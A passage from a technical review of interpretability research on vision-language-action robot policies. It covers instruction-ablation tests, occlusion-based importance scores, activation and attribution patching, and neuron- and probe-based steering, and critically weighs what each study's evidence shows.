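| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% | not reported |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% | 87.6% → 28% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | not reported | 97% → 0% | 83% → 67% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

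The goal suite gives the clearest evidence that models use language. Its ten tasks share a scene, so a robot that did the same thing regardless of the instruction would complete about one of them, or 10%. The four models tested there scored over 90% with the correct instruction and between 0% and 12% with an empty one.

In the object suite, the same OpenVLA-OFT architecture hardly needs an instruction, because the scene already identifies the task. The instruction matters more when the scene reveals less, though how much more varies between models. Fei and colleagues' conclusion fits OpenVLA-OFT in the object suite but not VLAs in general. They saw a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on long tasks, whereas Grant and colleagues found a drop of 86 points in the goal suite. This discrepancy is unresolved, but the two studies may have used different checkpoints.

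The figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA come from 500 episodes each, but each task began from the same layout every time, so each figure covers only ten starting scenes. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT with an empty instruction come from only 50 episodes each. The differences in the goal suite are large enough to hold despite both limitations.

OpenVLA-OFT's 96% also does not prove that it never uses the instruction in the object suite. The scene and the instruction both identify the target there, so either might be enough for the policy to succeed. Researchers can learn more by giving an instruction that conflicts with the scene. When Grant and colleagues named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of rollouts in the object suite, compared with 70% with no instruction and 93% with the correct one. The policy often followed the scene, but the wrong name seems to have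 had some influence. In the goal suite, a wrong name reduced success at the original task to zero.

This ambiguity also affects high scores on reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* reports 91.2% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, but a policy that ignored the wording could score well. A better test would give the robot instructions for different tasks in the same scene and count how often it does the one requested. Act2Answer does something similar by swapping the two pictures on the table.

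### Instructions with "not" and instructions with other names

Grant and colleagues also put "do not" in front of the instruction. π0.5 carried out the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%), compared with 26 of 30 (86.7%) without those words. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the negation clearly did not stop the policy from doing the task.

This result does not show that π0.5 ignores language, since the policy usually fails in the goal suite when the instruction is empty. "Do not pick up the soup" still contains all the words of the original instruction. Robot demonstrations normally show someone doing what the instruction asks, so they provide little training signal for how "not" should change the policy's behaviour. The policy may match the words to a trained task without processing the sentence as a whole.

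In another test, Grant and colleagues replaced the object's name and recorded where π0.5's gripper finished. The name explained 5.7% of the variation in final position in the object suite and 1.6% in the goal suite. Neither effect was statistically significant. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but does not use it to decide where to go.

The gripper's final position is a poor measure of whether changing the object's name changed the target. Every task in the object suite ends at the basket, so the gripper should finish in much the same place whichever item it carries. In the goal suite, changing only the object's name can also leave the destination the same. The gripper's position at the moment of grasping would be a more direct measure.

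### Measuring which parts of the image matter

To find out whether a policy depends on the spoon or on the wall behind it, a researcher has to change parts of the input separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, define a score for this. Let Xₜ be the sequence of image and word vectors at time t. Replace vector i with the average vector of its type, image or word, in the training data, and call the result X̃ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾. The score of token i is

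ISSᵢ = E[ Σₜ D_KL( π(· | Xₜ) ‖ π(· | X̃ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾) ) ]

Here π(· | Xₜ) is the policy's probability distribution over actions, and E is the average over recorded episodes. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A token that has no effect on the action scores zero. The researchers use an average vector because a vector of zeros could be unlike anything the model was trained on.

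If the actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ², the divergence simplifies to

D_KL = ‖a − ã‖² / (2σ²)

where a and ã are the mean predicted actions before and after the replacement. The score then depends only on how far the predicted action moves.

Replacing tokens one at a time is slow. With three cameras and 256 patches per image, it would take 768 runs of the model for every moment of an episode. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore blur random sets of patches instead, using 100 sets per moment. If mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is 0 when set k blurs patch i and 1 when it leaves the patch clear, the estimate is

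Sᵢ = 1 / (N(1 − p)) · Σₖ (1 − mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) ‖ãₖ − a‖²

where N is the number of sets, p is the probability that a patch stays clear, and ãₖ is the action predicted with set k. The result estimates how much the action changes, on average, when the blur covers patch i.

Each set also blurs other patches, so even an irrelevant patch gets a positive score. Suppose each patch has a 50% chance of being blurred, and the squared change in the action is 0.04 when the blur covers the spoon and 0.01 when it does not. The spoon's patch then scores 0.04, and a patch of bare wall scores the average of the two, 0.025. The ranking of the patches is therefore more meaningful than the scores.

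### Does dependence on the background predict failure?

Zhang and colleagues use these scores to calculate a nuisance ratio, the share of the highest-scoring image regions that show things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 tasks in the simulator RLBench and tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, running 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. The correlation between the nuisance ratio and the success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to do worse on tasks where it depended more on irrelevant regions.

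This supports, but does not establish, the idea that reliance on the background hurts generalisation. The researchers tried five cutoffs for what counts as highest-scoring, and −0.77 was the strongest of the five correlations. That correlation also pools trained tasks, where the policy succeeded in 59% of trials, with new tasks, where it succeeded in 24%. An unfamiliar scene could both lower success and spread the scores over the background, without one causing the other. All the results come from one policy, so they do not show that a developer could use the ratio to choose between policies.

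A second experiment compared the scores with attention weights, which many researchers plot to show which parts of an image a model focuses on. Zhang and colleagues altered irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and checked whether larger changes in each map went with larger changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their scores and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Some advantage is expected because their scores, unlike attention weights, are calculated from changes in the action.

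The squared difference can also mislead when there is more than one good action. If a robot can pass a mug on either side, blurring a patch of wall might change the prediction from left to right and give that patch a high score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single dominant way to act. Their definition of a nuisance is also too broad for some tasks, because a robot should take into account a distracting object it has to steer around. The calculation takes about 5.2 seconds per moment, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so it is useful for analysing recorded episodes but too slow to monitor a moving robot.

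### When the changed input is unnatural

A policy may fail a test because the changed input is strange, even if the missing information was not essential. When Grant and colleagues flipped the camera images, every model they tested failed every time. But a mirrored image shows an object on the left as being on the right, so even a policy that located objects perfectly would send the arm to the wrong side. The failures confirm that the models use the layout of the image, but they are little evidence of how well the models use it.

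SmolVLA's 0% in the object suite is harder to interpret. The model may need the instruction to choose an object, or it may fail when it gets text unlike any in its training. It also failed in a small test with one-token and irrelevant prompts, but those are unfamiliar too, so the test does not distinguish between the two explanations. Another SmolVLA checkpoint, trained on the simulated tabletop tasks of MetaWorld, fell only from 85% to 82% on easy tasks when given an empty instruction. The architecture can therefore work without an instruction, but this does not explain why the LIBERO version fails. A fluent instruction that names no object, such as "put the item in the basket", would better distinguish between the explanations.

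### Masking image regions inside the network

Changing an input also does not show which part of the network depends on it. When π0.5 fails with an empty instruction, for example, the words might have mattered to the backbone's choice of goal or to the movement the expert generates. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, tried to find where a policy uses visual information by masking image regions at different depths in the network.

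The researchers tested OpenVLA, π0 and their own QwenVLA-OFT on 1,500 recordings from BridgeData V2. An object detector marked the robot arm, the object it was handling and the area where they met. At one layer, the researchers set some or all of the vectors for those regions to zero, let the remaining layers run normally and measured the error in the predicted action. Zeroing vectors in the early layers raised the error substantially in all three models. The effect shrank with depth, and in the deepest layers even zeroing the vectors for all the marked regions changed the error only slightly.

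Luo and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers underuse visual information. However, attention in the early layers may have copied the spoon's location from the image patches to the positions that produce the action. Removing the patches after that would do little harm, even though the action still depended on information from them. The effect of removing them must also disappear by the end of any such network, because no position can attend to the patches after the last layer.

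Their attempt to fix the problem gives their explanation some support. They connected a second vision encoder, DINOv3, to the last 16 layers of QwenVLA-OFT, and average success on ten RLBench tasks rose from 69% to 83%. On four of those tasks, the original model scored 65.5%, a version given the DINOv3 features at the input scored 73%, and the version with DINOv3 connected to the later layers scored 88%. That last version also discards image patches that seem irrelevant, so the depth of the connection may not account for the whole difference.

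Extra visual features could help the deep layers even if those layers already used the existing ones well, so the improvement does not show how the original model works. Setting vectors to zero also gives the later layers inputs they never received in training. A more informative experiment would replace the patch vectors with those from a real scene in which the spoon lies somewhere else, and check whether the arm moves to the new location. Grant and colleagues' activation swaps, which copy internal states from one task's rollout into another's, are closer to this experiment.

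## Locating decisions inside the model by swapping activations

In activation patching, a researcher replaces one of a model's internal states with a state the same model produced for another real input. Luo and colleagues instead set the state to zero.

### Three runs of the same model

The method comes from research on language models. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second to get the normal answer. The researcher then runs the second prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

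Let M be a number that describes the output, such as the probability of "Paris" or how far a gripper moves to the right. For a source input A and a target input B, the effect of the state h at layer ℓ and position i is

effect(ℓ, i) = M(B, with hₗ,ᵢ replaced by its value for A) − M(B)

A large effect means that the copied activations were enough to change the output in that context. The same information may also exist elsewhere, so a small effect may only mean that other positions hold a copy. The result also depends on how much the researcher replaces. If the researcher swaps every position at one layer, all later layers receive exactly what they received in the source run, so the output must match the source run's output regardless of what the model has learned.

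### Swapping states throughout a rollout

A single patch changes one prediction, but a robot makes many predictions in the course of a task. Grant and colleagues therefore extended the method to whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A, then put it in the scene for task B. At every timestep t, they overwrote the residual stream H at the chosen layers:

Hₜ(B, ℓ) ← Hₜ(A, ℓ)

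In π0.5, they did this at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, for all 50 positions of the action chunk.

To decide which task the robot was following, they compared its action aₜ with the actions from ordinary rollouts of both tasks:

Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

A positive value means the action points more toward task A. The override rate is the share of cases that are positive after removing ties, which are values between −0.05 and 0.05. The table also gives the rate with ties included, which the researchers calculated from the gripper's velocity for two of the models.

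| Model | Override rate | Ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The swap disrupts task B in every model, but only π0.5 clearly follows task A by both measures. X-VLA's rate falls by almost half, partly because 60% of its steps were ties. GR00T's commands pointed towards task A in slightly more than half of the cases, but its gripper almost always moved more as it would in task B. The 57.0% for commands covers 270 episodes and the 6.7% for gripper movement covers 180, but that difference in coverage is too small to explain the gap.

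The rates for GR00T and SmolVLA are also close to what a random disturbance would produce. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 random vectors of the same length as the recorded ones, the override rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes. A random movement is about equally likely to resemble either task, so chance is near 50%. This control shows that the content of the recorded states matters in π0.5. They did not run it on the other two models, so 52.1% and 57.0% could reflect either confusion or a partial switch to task A.

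SmolVLA's figure has two further problems. It averages the rates for swaps in the action expert (78.6%) and swaps in the backbone (25.6%). The swap was also weaker than in the other models, because it replaced only what each layer's feed-forward block added to the residual stream. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its expert alternating between reading the backbone and processing the actions, but the weaker swap alone may explain it.

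The override rate can be high even when the robot does not perform task A properly. When the researchers shuffled the recorded timesteps of π0.5, the rate fell only from 100% to 87.0% across 54 episodes. They therefore also used dynamic time warping to compare the shapes of the gripper's paths. By this measure, the path was closer to task A in 90.7% of episodes in LIBERO's goal suite and 86.4% in the spatial suite, but in only 45.8% of 24 long-task episodes.

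### Why the arm returned to the old position

The researchers repeated the swap on a real UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, including putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the stacking states, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials despite the instruction to move the toy. When they injected the toy-moving states under the stacking instruction, the arm moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials and reached for it but failed to grasp it in the other eight. The arm did the uninstructed task in none of 49 trials without a swap and in one of 48 trials with random vectors.

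Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. When they injected the recorded states, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It closed on nothing, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. They conclude that the expert contains a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed places in the workspace.

The way π0.5 generates actions suggests a simpler explanation. During the recording, the expert's predictions turned the initial noise ω_A into the action a_A, so the steps together subtracted ω_A − a_A. Replacing the expert's final layers makes it repeat those predictions whatever the cameras show. If the new run starts from noise ω_B, the result is

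ω_B − (ω_A − a_A) = a_A + (ω_B − ω_A)

When both runs use the same noise, the last term disappears and the output is exactly the recorded action. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the recorded noise on the real arm. The arm therefore repeated the recorded commands and went to where the object had been. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would have gone to the old position, because the swap prevents its current view from affecting the action.

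The 50 trials show that the swap can replay a movement, but they don't show much about what normally determines where π0.5 moves. With the ordinary instruction and unchanged activations, the policy reached for the object in its new place, so it seems to have located the object from the image, at least for displacements of this size.

The simulated runs did not use matched noise, so the extra term remained. In two test draws, it produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action length of 1.03. The direction of movement over an episode still matched task A, perhaps because much of the noise averaged out. Replay would also explain why the override rate stayed at 54 of 54 episodes when the fine-tuning data was cut tenfold, because any competent policy should repeat its recorded actions under this swap.

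After a partial swap, the current scene still has some influence on the movement. The researchers mixed the two states as (1 − α)h_B + αh_A and ran 35 episodes at each value of α. Four episodes followed task A at α = 0.25, and 34 did at α = 0.5. Success at task B fell from 97.1% without a swap to 54.3% at α = 0.25 and 8.6% at α = 0.5. The recorded state's influence therefore grows with its share of the mix, rather than switching on a complete program. But mixing states so close to the output may do little more than mix the two sets of commands.

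Tests that change only the scene give better evidence for fixed positions, such as those in which π0.5's arm went to where a moved object used to be. Grant and colleagues also report that π0.5 failed a long LIBERO task from all 25 starting states in one consecutive range but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. The policy evidently had the skill but could not use it from certain layouts.

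### Does the backbone choose the goal?

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. In SmolVLA, swapping the expert's states usually sent the arm to the wrong place, while swapping the backbone's states tended to make the arm stall until time ran out. These results fit their proposal, although stalling could also mean that the expert received a combination of states it couldn't use.

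In a more direct test, the researchers removed the policy's stated goal and restored it by editing the backbone. They first replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length. Then, at one backbone layer, they either replaced the states at the instruction positions with the average states recorded with the true instruction, or added the average difference between the true-instruction and filler states. The table shows successes at the intended task.

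| Model | Filler only | Filler with backbone edit | Filler with random edit | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 137/150 | 6/150 | 139/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 44/50 | 0/150 | 46/50 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 | 91/100 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 | 86/90 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 | 30/30 |

The edit restored much or nearly all of the lost success in four models. It had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, instructions and actions in a single stack of layers.

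This is good evidence that the edited states carry the goal, but weaker evidence that the backbone selects it. The instruction enters these models through the backbone, so copying its states at an early layer is almost the same as putting the words back. The depth of the edit is more informative, because in π0.5 edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, while a pilot at layers 9 and 13 found no effect. By the middle of the backbone, the information had probably moved from the instruction to other positions. The test also supplied a goal where there was none, so it does not show whether such an edit could override a competing instruction.

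Linear probes add modest support. They could identify the goal from π0.5's backbone with up to 76.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% from the expert. Both parts therefore contain information about the goal, but the probes do not show where the model turns the word "spoon" into a place to reach for.

### Separating the object from its location

In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) designed their swaps to answer that question. They studied π0.5 and two VLAs with 36-layer backbones, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They photographed 13 pairs of household objects on a table, with each pair in both left–right arrangements, and combined every scene with an instruction to pick up one object or the other.

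Suppose the original scene has a spoon on the left and a fork on the right, and the instruction asks for the spoon. The researchers copy states from a second run that differs in the request, the layout or both. The result depends on what the copied states contain:

| Difference in the second run | States carry the layout | States carry the requested object | States carry the target location |
|---|---|---|---|
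| Layout and request | Arm switches to the right | Arm switches to the right | Arm stays on the left |
| Request only | Arm stays on the left | Arm switches to the right | Arm switches to the right |
| Layout only | Arm switches to the right | Arm stays on the left | Arm switches to the right |

The first row is the most useful. In the second run, the fork is on the left and the instruction names the fork, so the target is on the left in both runs. A copied state that means "left" changes nothing. A state that means "fork" sends the arm to the right, where the fork lies in the original scene, and so does one that means "the spoon is on the right".

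To measure the result, Swann and colleagues use a score E for how far the predicted path shifts towards the other object. In simplified notation,

E = (p̂ − p)·(p′ − p) / ‖p′ − p‖²

where p is the original path, p′ is the path to the other object in the same scene, and p̂ is the path after the swap. No shift gives 0 and a complete switch gives 1. If the other object is 30 centimetres to the right, a shift of 15 centimetres to the right scores 0.5, but a shift of 15 centimetres upwards scores 0. Because E can miss such movements, the researchers also measured the total displacement in millimetres, and the same layers stood out.

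They first swapped only what the expert receives from the backbone, leaving the backbone's own computation unchanged. In all three models, the effect was concentrated in one to three middle or later layers of the backbone. In the comparison where the target stayed in the same place, the magnitude of E never exceeded 0.022 at any single layer or group of three adjacent layers. The expert therefore seems to receive a place to reach for, with the choice of object already made. This place may be encoded as coordinates or as a rough movement plan, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

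Next, they swapped states inside the backbone to see how it arrives at that place. In the early layers, image positions carry the layout, and swapping the image positions of the most influential camera brought E close to 1. The position of the object's name carries the identity of the requested object, but its influence weakens with depth. In later layers, text positions begin to carry the target's location, even though the text itself doesn't describe any locations. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, swapping just four text positions (the object's name, the full stop after the task and two occurrences of "the") produced 89% of the effect of swapping all of them.

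The route that instruction information takes through the model depends on which positions can attend to each other. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the image comes before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so changing only the instruction leaves the image states unchanged. In π0.5, attention runs both ways, and swapping image states in the middle layers can redirect the arm even when both runs use the same image, because those states already contain information from the instruction. Searching for the goal only in π0.5's text positions would therefore miss part of it.

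VLMs that do not control robots show a similar progression. When *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) swapped the locations of objects in questions about their relative positions, the most effective place to patch shifted from the scene to the objects' names and then to the final token as layers got deeper. VLAs may therefore inherit this progression from the backbone's pretraining, but testing this would require patching the same model before and after robot training.

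### Testing the narrow band by retraining

If the information the expert needs comes through a few layers, a policy should still work when the expert can read only those layers. Swann and colleagues tested this by training versions of MolmoBot with fewer connections between the backbone and the expert. They ran each version on the same 3,000 simulated episodes, in which a robot in an unfamiliar house had to pick up and place objects.

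| Layers the expert can read | Success |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 46.9% |
| Layers 23 to 25 | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 only, adapted from the released model | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 only, adapted from the released model | 17.8% |

With three connections instead of 36, the policy performed about as well as the original. The standard error of the difference is roughly 1.3 points, so a loss of more than about three points is unlikely. The policy also used a third less computation, because the backbone could stop at layer 25.

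The 17.8% for layer 12 is best compared with the 44.5% for layer 24, since both policies have a single connection and started from the released model. The gap of almost 27 points shows that the choice of layer still matters a great deal after 50,000 further training steps. But the expert that reads layer 12 also loses the benefit of all the later layers, so its weaker result could come from a lack of general processing as well as from the missing target location.

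The retraining test also cannot show that the original MolmoBot uses only three layers, because training may have moved useful information into the remaining connections. Swaps in the released models suggest that it uses other layers too. Although the band carries most of the influence, replacing what the expert received from every layer except the strongest one to three still shifted the arm's path appreciably.

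π0.5 gave a similar result on a real arm. A version whose expert could read only layers 14 to 16 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, and one with all 18 connections succeeded in 64. With samples of this size, a true difference of ten points in either direction would be easy to miss. The saving in computation was only about 5%, because π0.5's expert reuses keys and values that the backbone has already computed.

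### Where the two studies disagree

Grant and colleagues place the coordinates in the expert, whereas Swann and colleagues find that the backbone computes the target location and passes it to the expert. They disagree largely because they swapped activations in different places. In π0.5, the expert reads the target mainly at layers 14 to 16, and Grant and colleagues overwrote the expert's output at layers 16 and 17. By then, the expert's state should reflect the location whether the expert stored it in training or had just received it from the backbone. Their swap erases that location either way, so it cannot show where the location came from.

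Swann and colleagues changed the backbone's states while the expert kept computing, which is a better test of that question, but they did this only at the first timestep, when the arm had not moved and both objects were in view of the cameras. During a grasp, the gripper may hide the object, and the expert may then depend more on the arm's position. The retrained policies completed whole tasks, which suggests that the same few layers are sufficient later in a rollout but does not show what information passes through them.

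The two versions of π0.5 were also trained differently. Swann and colleagues used the DROID robot set-up. DROID's recordings are varied, so a policy trained on them has to find objects in new places, whereas a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO can succeed by remembering positions. The backbone might therefore supply an object's current location in the DROID version and a remembered location in the LIBERO version.

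A useful next experiment would apply the three comparisons to the LIBERO version of π0.5 with the target in an unfamiliar place. It would replace the backbone states that the expert receives with states from a run in which the arm correctly goes to the new place. If the arm then reached the target in a scene where it normally fails, the backbone would be the more likely source of the failure. If the arm still went to the old place, the more likely source would be the expert.

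### A shortcut based on gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every state the researcher wants to test. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched each of the 1,152 attention heads in a VLM on 200 pairs of inputs, which required 230,400 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

It is common to call the two inputs clean and corrupted. For a robot, the clean input might contain the correct instruction and the corrupted one an instruction with "left" changed to "right". The estimated effect of restoring the clean state at layer ℓ is

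(h_clean − h_corrupt) · ∇M

where ∇M is the gradient of the output measure M with respect to that layer's state in the corrupted run. One backward pass supplies this gradient for every layer at once.

The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between the two states. For example, if M = h² and the swap changes h from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the estimated effect is 0 because the slope at h = 0 is zero.

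In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the shortcut with true patching in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's long tasks and changed the instructions in five ways, from substituting a synonym to deleting the text. M was the flow-matching loss, measured against the original demonstration. They used the shortcut to estimate the effect of every layer, then patched some layers to check the estimates.

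The estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. For changes of direction, the estimates were near zero at four of π0.5's layers, where true patching found substantial effects with the opposite sign. Excluding these cases raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they do not fully explain the low correlation.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the straight-line assumption becomes less accurate as a change passes through more layers. That cannot be the only reason the shortcut works worse for π0.5, since its expert has 18 layers and the action module of GR00T N1.7 has 32. The two models also differ in how the expert takes input from the backbone, but the experiment did not isolate this difference. For π0.5, the shortcut is a poor way to choose which layers to study. The paper's finding that π0.5 is more sensitive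 to changed verbs than to changed nouns is also less certain, because it relies on the estimated effects.

### Large effects with little change in representation

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each changed instruction altered the expert's internal states. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs that were similar in one set of states are still similar in another. A score of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged.

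In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction such as "left" had some of the largest estimated effects on the action but almost no effect on CKA. Deleting the instruction changed CKA much more. This gap between causal effect and representational change was less clear in π0.5, where CKA stayed fairly stable under most changes.

A small change can have a large effect if later layers are very sensitive to it. Suppose a state changes from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), and the arm's sideways movement is 20 times the second entry. The two states point in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.999, but the movement changes from 2 to −2. Wulff and Cangelosi propose something similar for words such as "left" and "right", which occur in similar contexts and probably have similar vectors.

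CKA could also miss a large change. It subtracts the average state before comparing patterns, so adding the same vector to every state leaves the score at exactly 1. If reversing a direction mostly adds a constant vector, the states may have moved a long way without affecting CKA. Measuring the distance between each clean state and its corrupted counterpart would distinguish such a shift from a small change.

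Conversely, a clear difference in a model's internal states may have little effect on what the robot does. Grant and colleagues trained probes that identified the type of prompt from a model's late layers with more than 99% accuracy, even though some of the models barely needed the instruction when the scene made the task obvious.

The interventions on language cannot distinguish a model that correctly followed a reversed instruction from one whose predictions were disrupted by it. Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so both models would have a high loss. Telling them apart would require comparing the prediction for "put the mug on the right plate" with a demonstration of the arm moving to the right plate, or letting the robot carry out the new instruction.

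## Reading and steering individual features

Activation patching can show that a state affects a robot's movement, but that state may encode an object's name, its position and the gripper's height at once. To separate these properties, researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each correspond to one property. Steering means pushing the activations along such a direction. If pushing along a direction labelled "high" makes the arm lift a spoon higher and changes little else, researchers have tied one aspect of the behaviour to one feature, which is much more specific than tying it to a layer.

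### Reading words from the weights

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, whose neurons each add a fixed vector to the residual stream:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for the input x, and wᵢ is that neuron's value vector. A language model turns its final state into token scores by multiplying it by an output matrix. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) multiplied the value vectors by the same matrix to find which tokens each neuron promotes. For example, one neuron in layer 15 of a π0 model promotes "tough", "strength" and "strongest".

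In a random sample of ten neurons per layer, recognisable patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, the VLM it came from. Häon and colleagues conclude that robot training leaves much of the model's knowledge of concepts in place. But a value vector can also survive because its neuron rarely fires on robot data. The gradient for wᵢ is proportional to fᵢ(x), so the vector then gets very little training signal.

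Steering tests whether the neurons matter. To make OpenVLA "fast" or "slow", the researchers picked 10 or 20 neurons by hand from their top tokens. For "up", they represented each of the model's roughly 352,000 neurons by its top five tokens, grouped similar neurons automatically and chose the group closest to the word. During a rollout, they held the activations of the chosen neurons at a constant α, which changes the block's output by

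Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ, summed over the chosen neurons

On LIBERO's long tasks, the gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The effect depended heavily on the settings, with effect sizes ranging from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the difference was tiny and apparently reversed. The "up" neurons moved the gripper by 0.098 on average when they came from all layers, 0.086 when they came from the later half and only 0.007 when they came from the earlier half. However, the study measured this movement along the simulator's y-axis, and height in LIBERO is normally the z-axis, so it is unclear how much of it was upward.

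The tests on a real UR5 arm had better controls. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations in which the arm carried a toy penguin at different heights or a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. They set six neurons to 10 and recorded 10 rollouts. The "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, while six random neurons changed little. Adding the corresponding word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. Since nothing in the fine-tuning data linked the word "low" to a low lift, the link probably came from earlier training.

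The "high" and "fast" neurons made almost no difference, perhaps because the robot already moved high and fast. The labels are also imprecise, as one of the "high" neurons promotes "low" too. The speed result concerns only predicted actions. At each step, the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done, but the robot carried out the unsteered action. The test therefore does not show that a robot steered this way would move more slowly and still finish the task.

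### What a probe can read and the robot ignores

Linear probes find a direction from labelled examples instead of from the vocabulary. Grant and colleagues trained probes that identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. In an earlier abstract, they concluded that language is "read but not used", but their later tests with empty instructions contradict this for π0.5.

Negation is a clearer case of unused information. When the study's prompts contained "do not", π0.5 almost always carried out the forbidden task. As a simplified example, suppose a state is h = (0.3, 1), where the first entry gives the target's position and the second is 1 if the instruction contains "not". If later layers multiply the first entry by 2 and the second by 0 to get the movement, a probe can read the negation perfectly, but changing that entry has no effect on the movement. The probes in the Act2Answer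 study found answers that the robots did not act on, but they don't show whether later layers used those answers.

An activation direction can help an engineer predict failures even if the policy does not use it. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla tried to predict from π0.5's internal signals which LIBERO rollouts would fail. The best signal was the confidence of a probe for the direction of movement. Such a warning needs only a reliable correlation, but showing that an activation direction contributes to a behaviour requires changing that direction.

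### Steering with a probe

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a probe both to read a property and to correct it. They average the vectors at all positions of a layer into one vector x and train the probe to predict a number, such as how high the arm will lift:

ξ̂ = W·x + b

If the prediction exceeds an allowed maximum, they add to every position the smallest vector that brings it back to the limit:

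u = (ξₘₐₓ − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

For example, let W = (3, 4), the predicted lift be 0.15 metres and the limit be 0.10 metres. Then u = −0.05 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers the prediction by 0.05 metres, to the limit. A corresponding formula enforces a minimum, and the method adds nothing when the prediction is already within the limits. Häon and colleagues' method, by contrast, holds the neurons at the same value however high the arm was going to lift.

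Buurmeijer and colleagues tested this on π0.5, with 100 simulated rollouts for the wine bottle task and 50 rollouts on a real robot arm for each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers preferred.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Probe-based control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
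| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The researchers also set limits on lift height in simulation. Value vectors kept the lift below 10 centimetres in about 74% of rollouts but never raised it above 20 centimetres, similar to the UR5 results, where "low" had worked and "high" had not. The probe-based method improved compliance with both limits and kept task success high. But clipping the arm's commands also worked well, so a developer can enforce a height limit without access to the network's internals, although clipping offers no obvious way to choose between objects such as a banana and a fork.

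The formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction stays within the limits, and about a quarter of the bottle and mug rollouts still ended in the wrong grasp. We also can't infer what the direction means from good control. The labels for the blender task record which object the robot took, so the direction could represent the fork, its place on the table or the start of a reach towards it.

Across four VLAs, readability also differed more between simulated and real data than between any two architectures. Probes recovered the arm's current position better than its next movement, which is unsurprising for models that receive the arm's state as an input. Buurmeijer and colleagues had reported in a workshop abstract that movement was hard to read linearly from OpenVLA.

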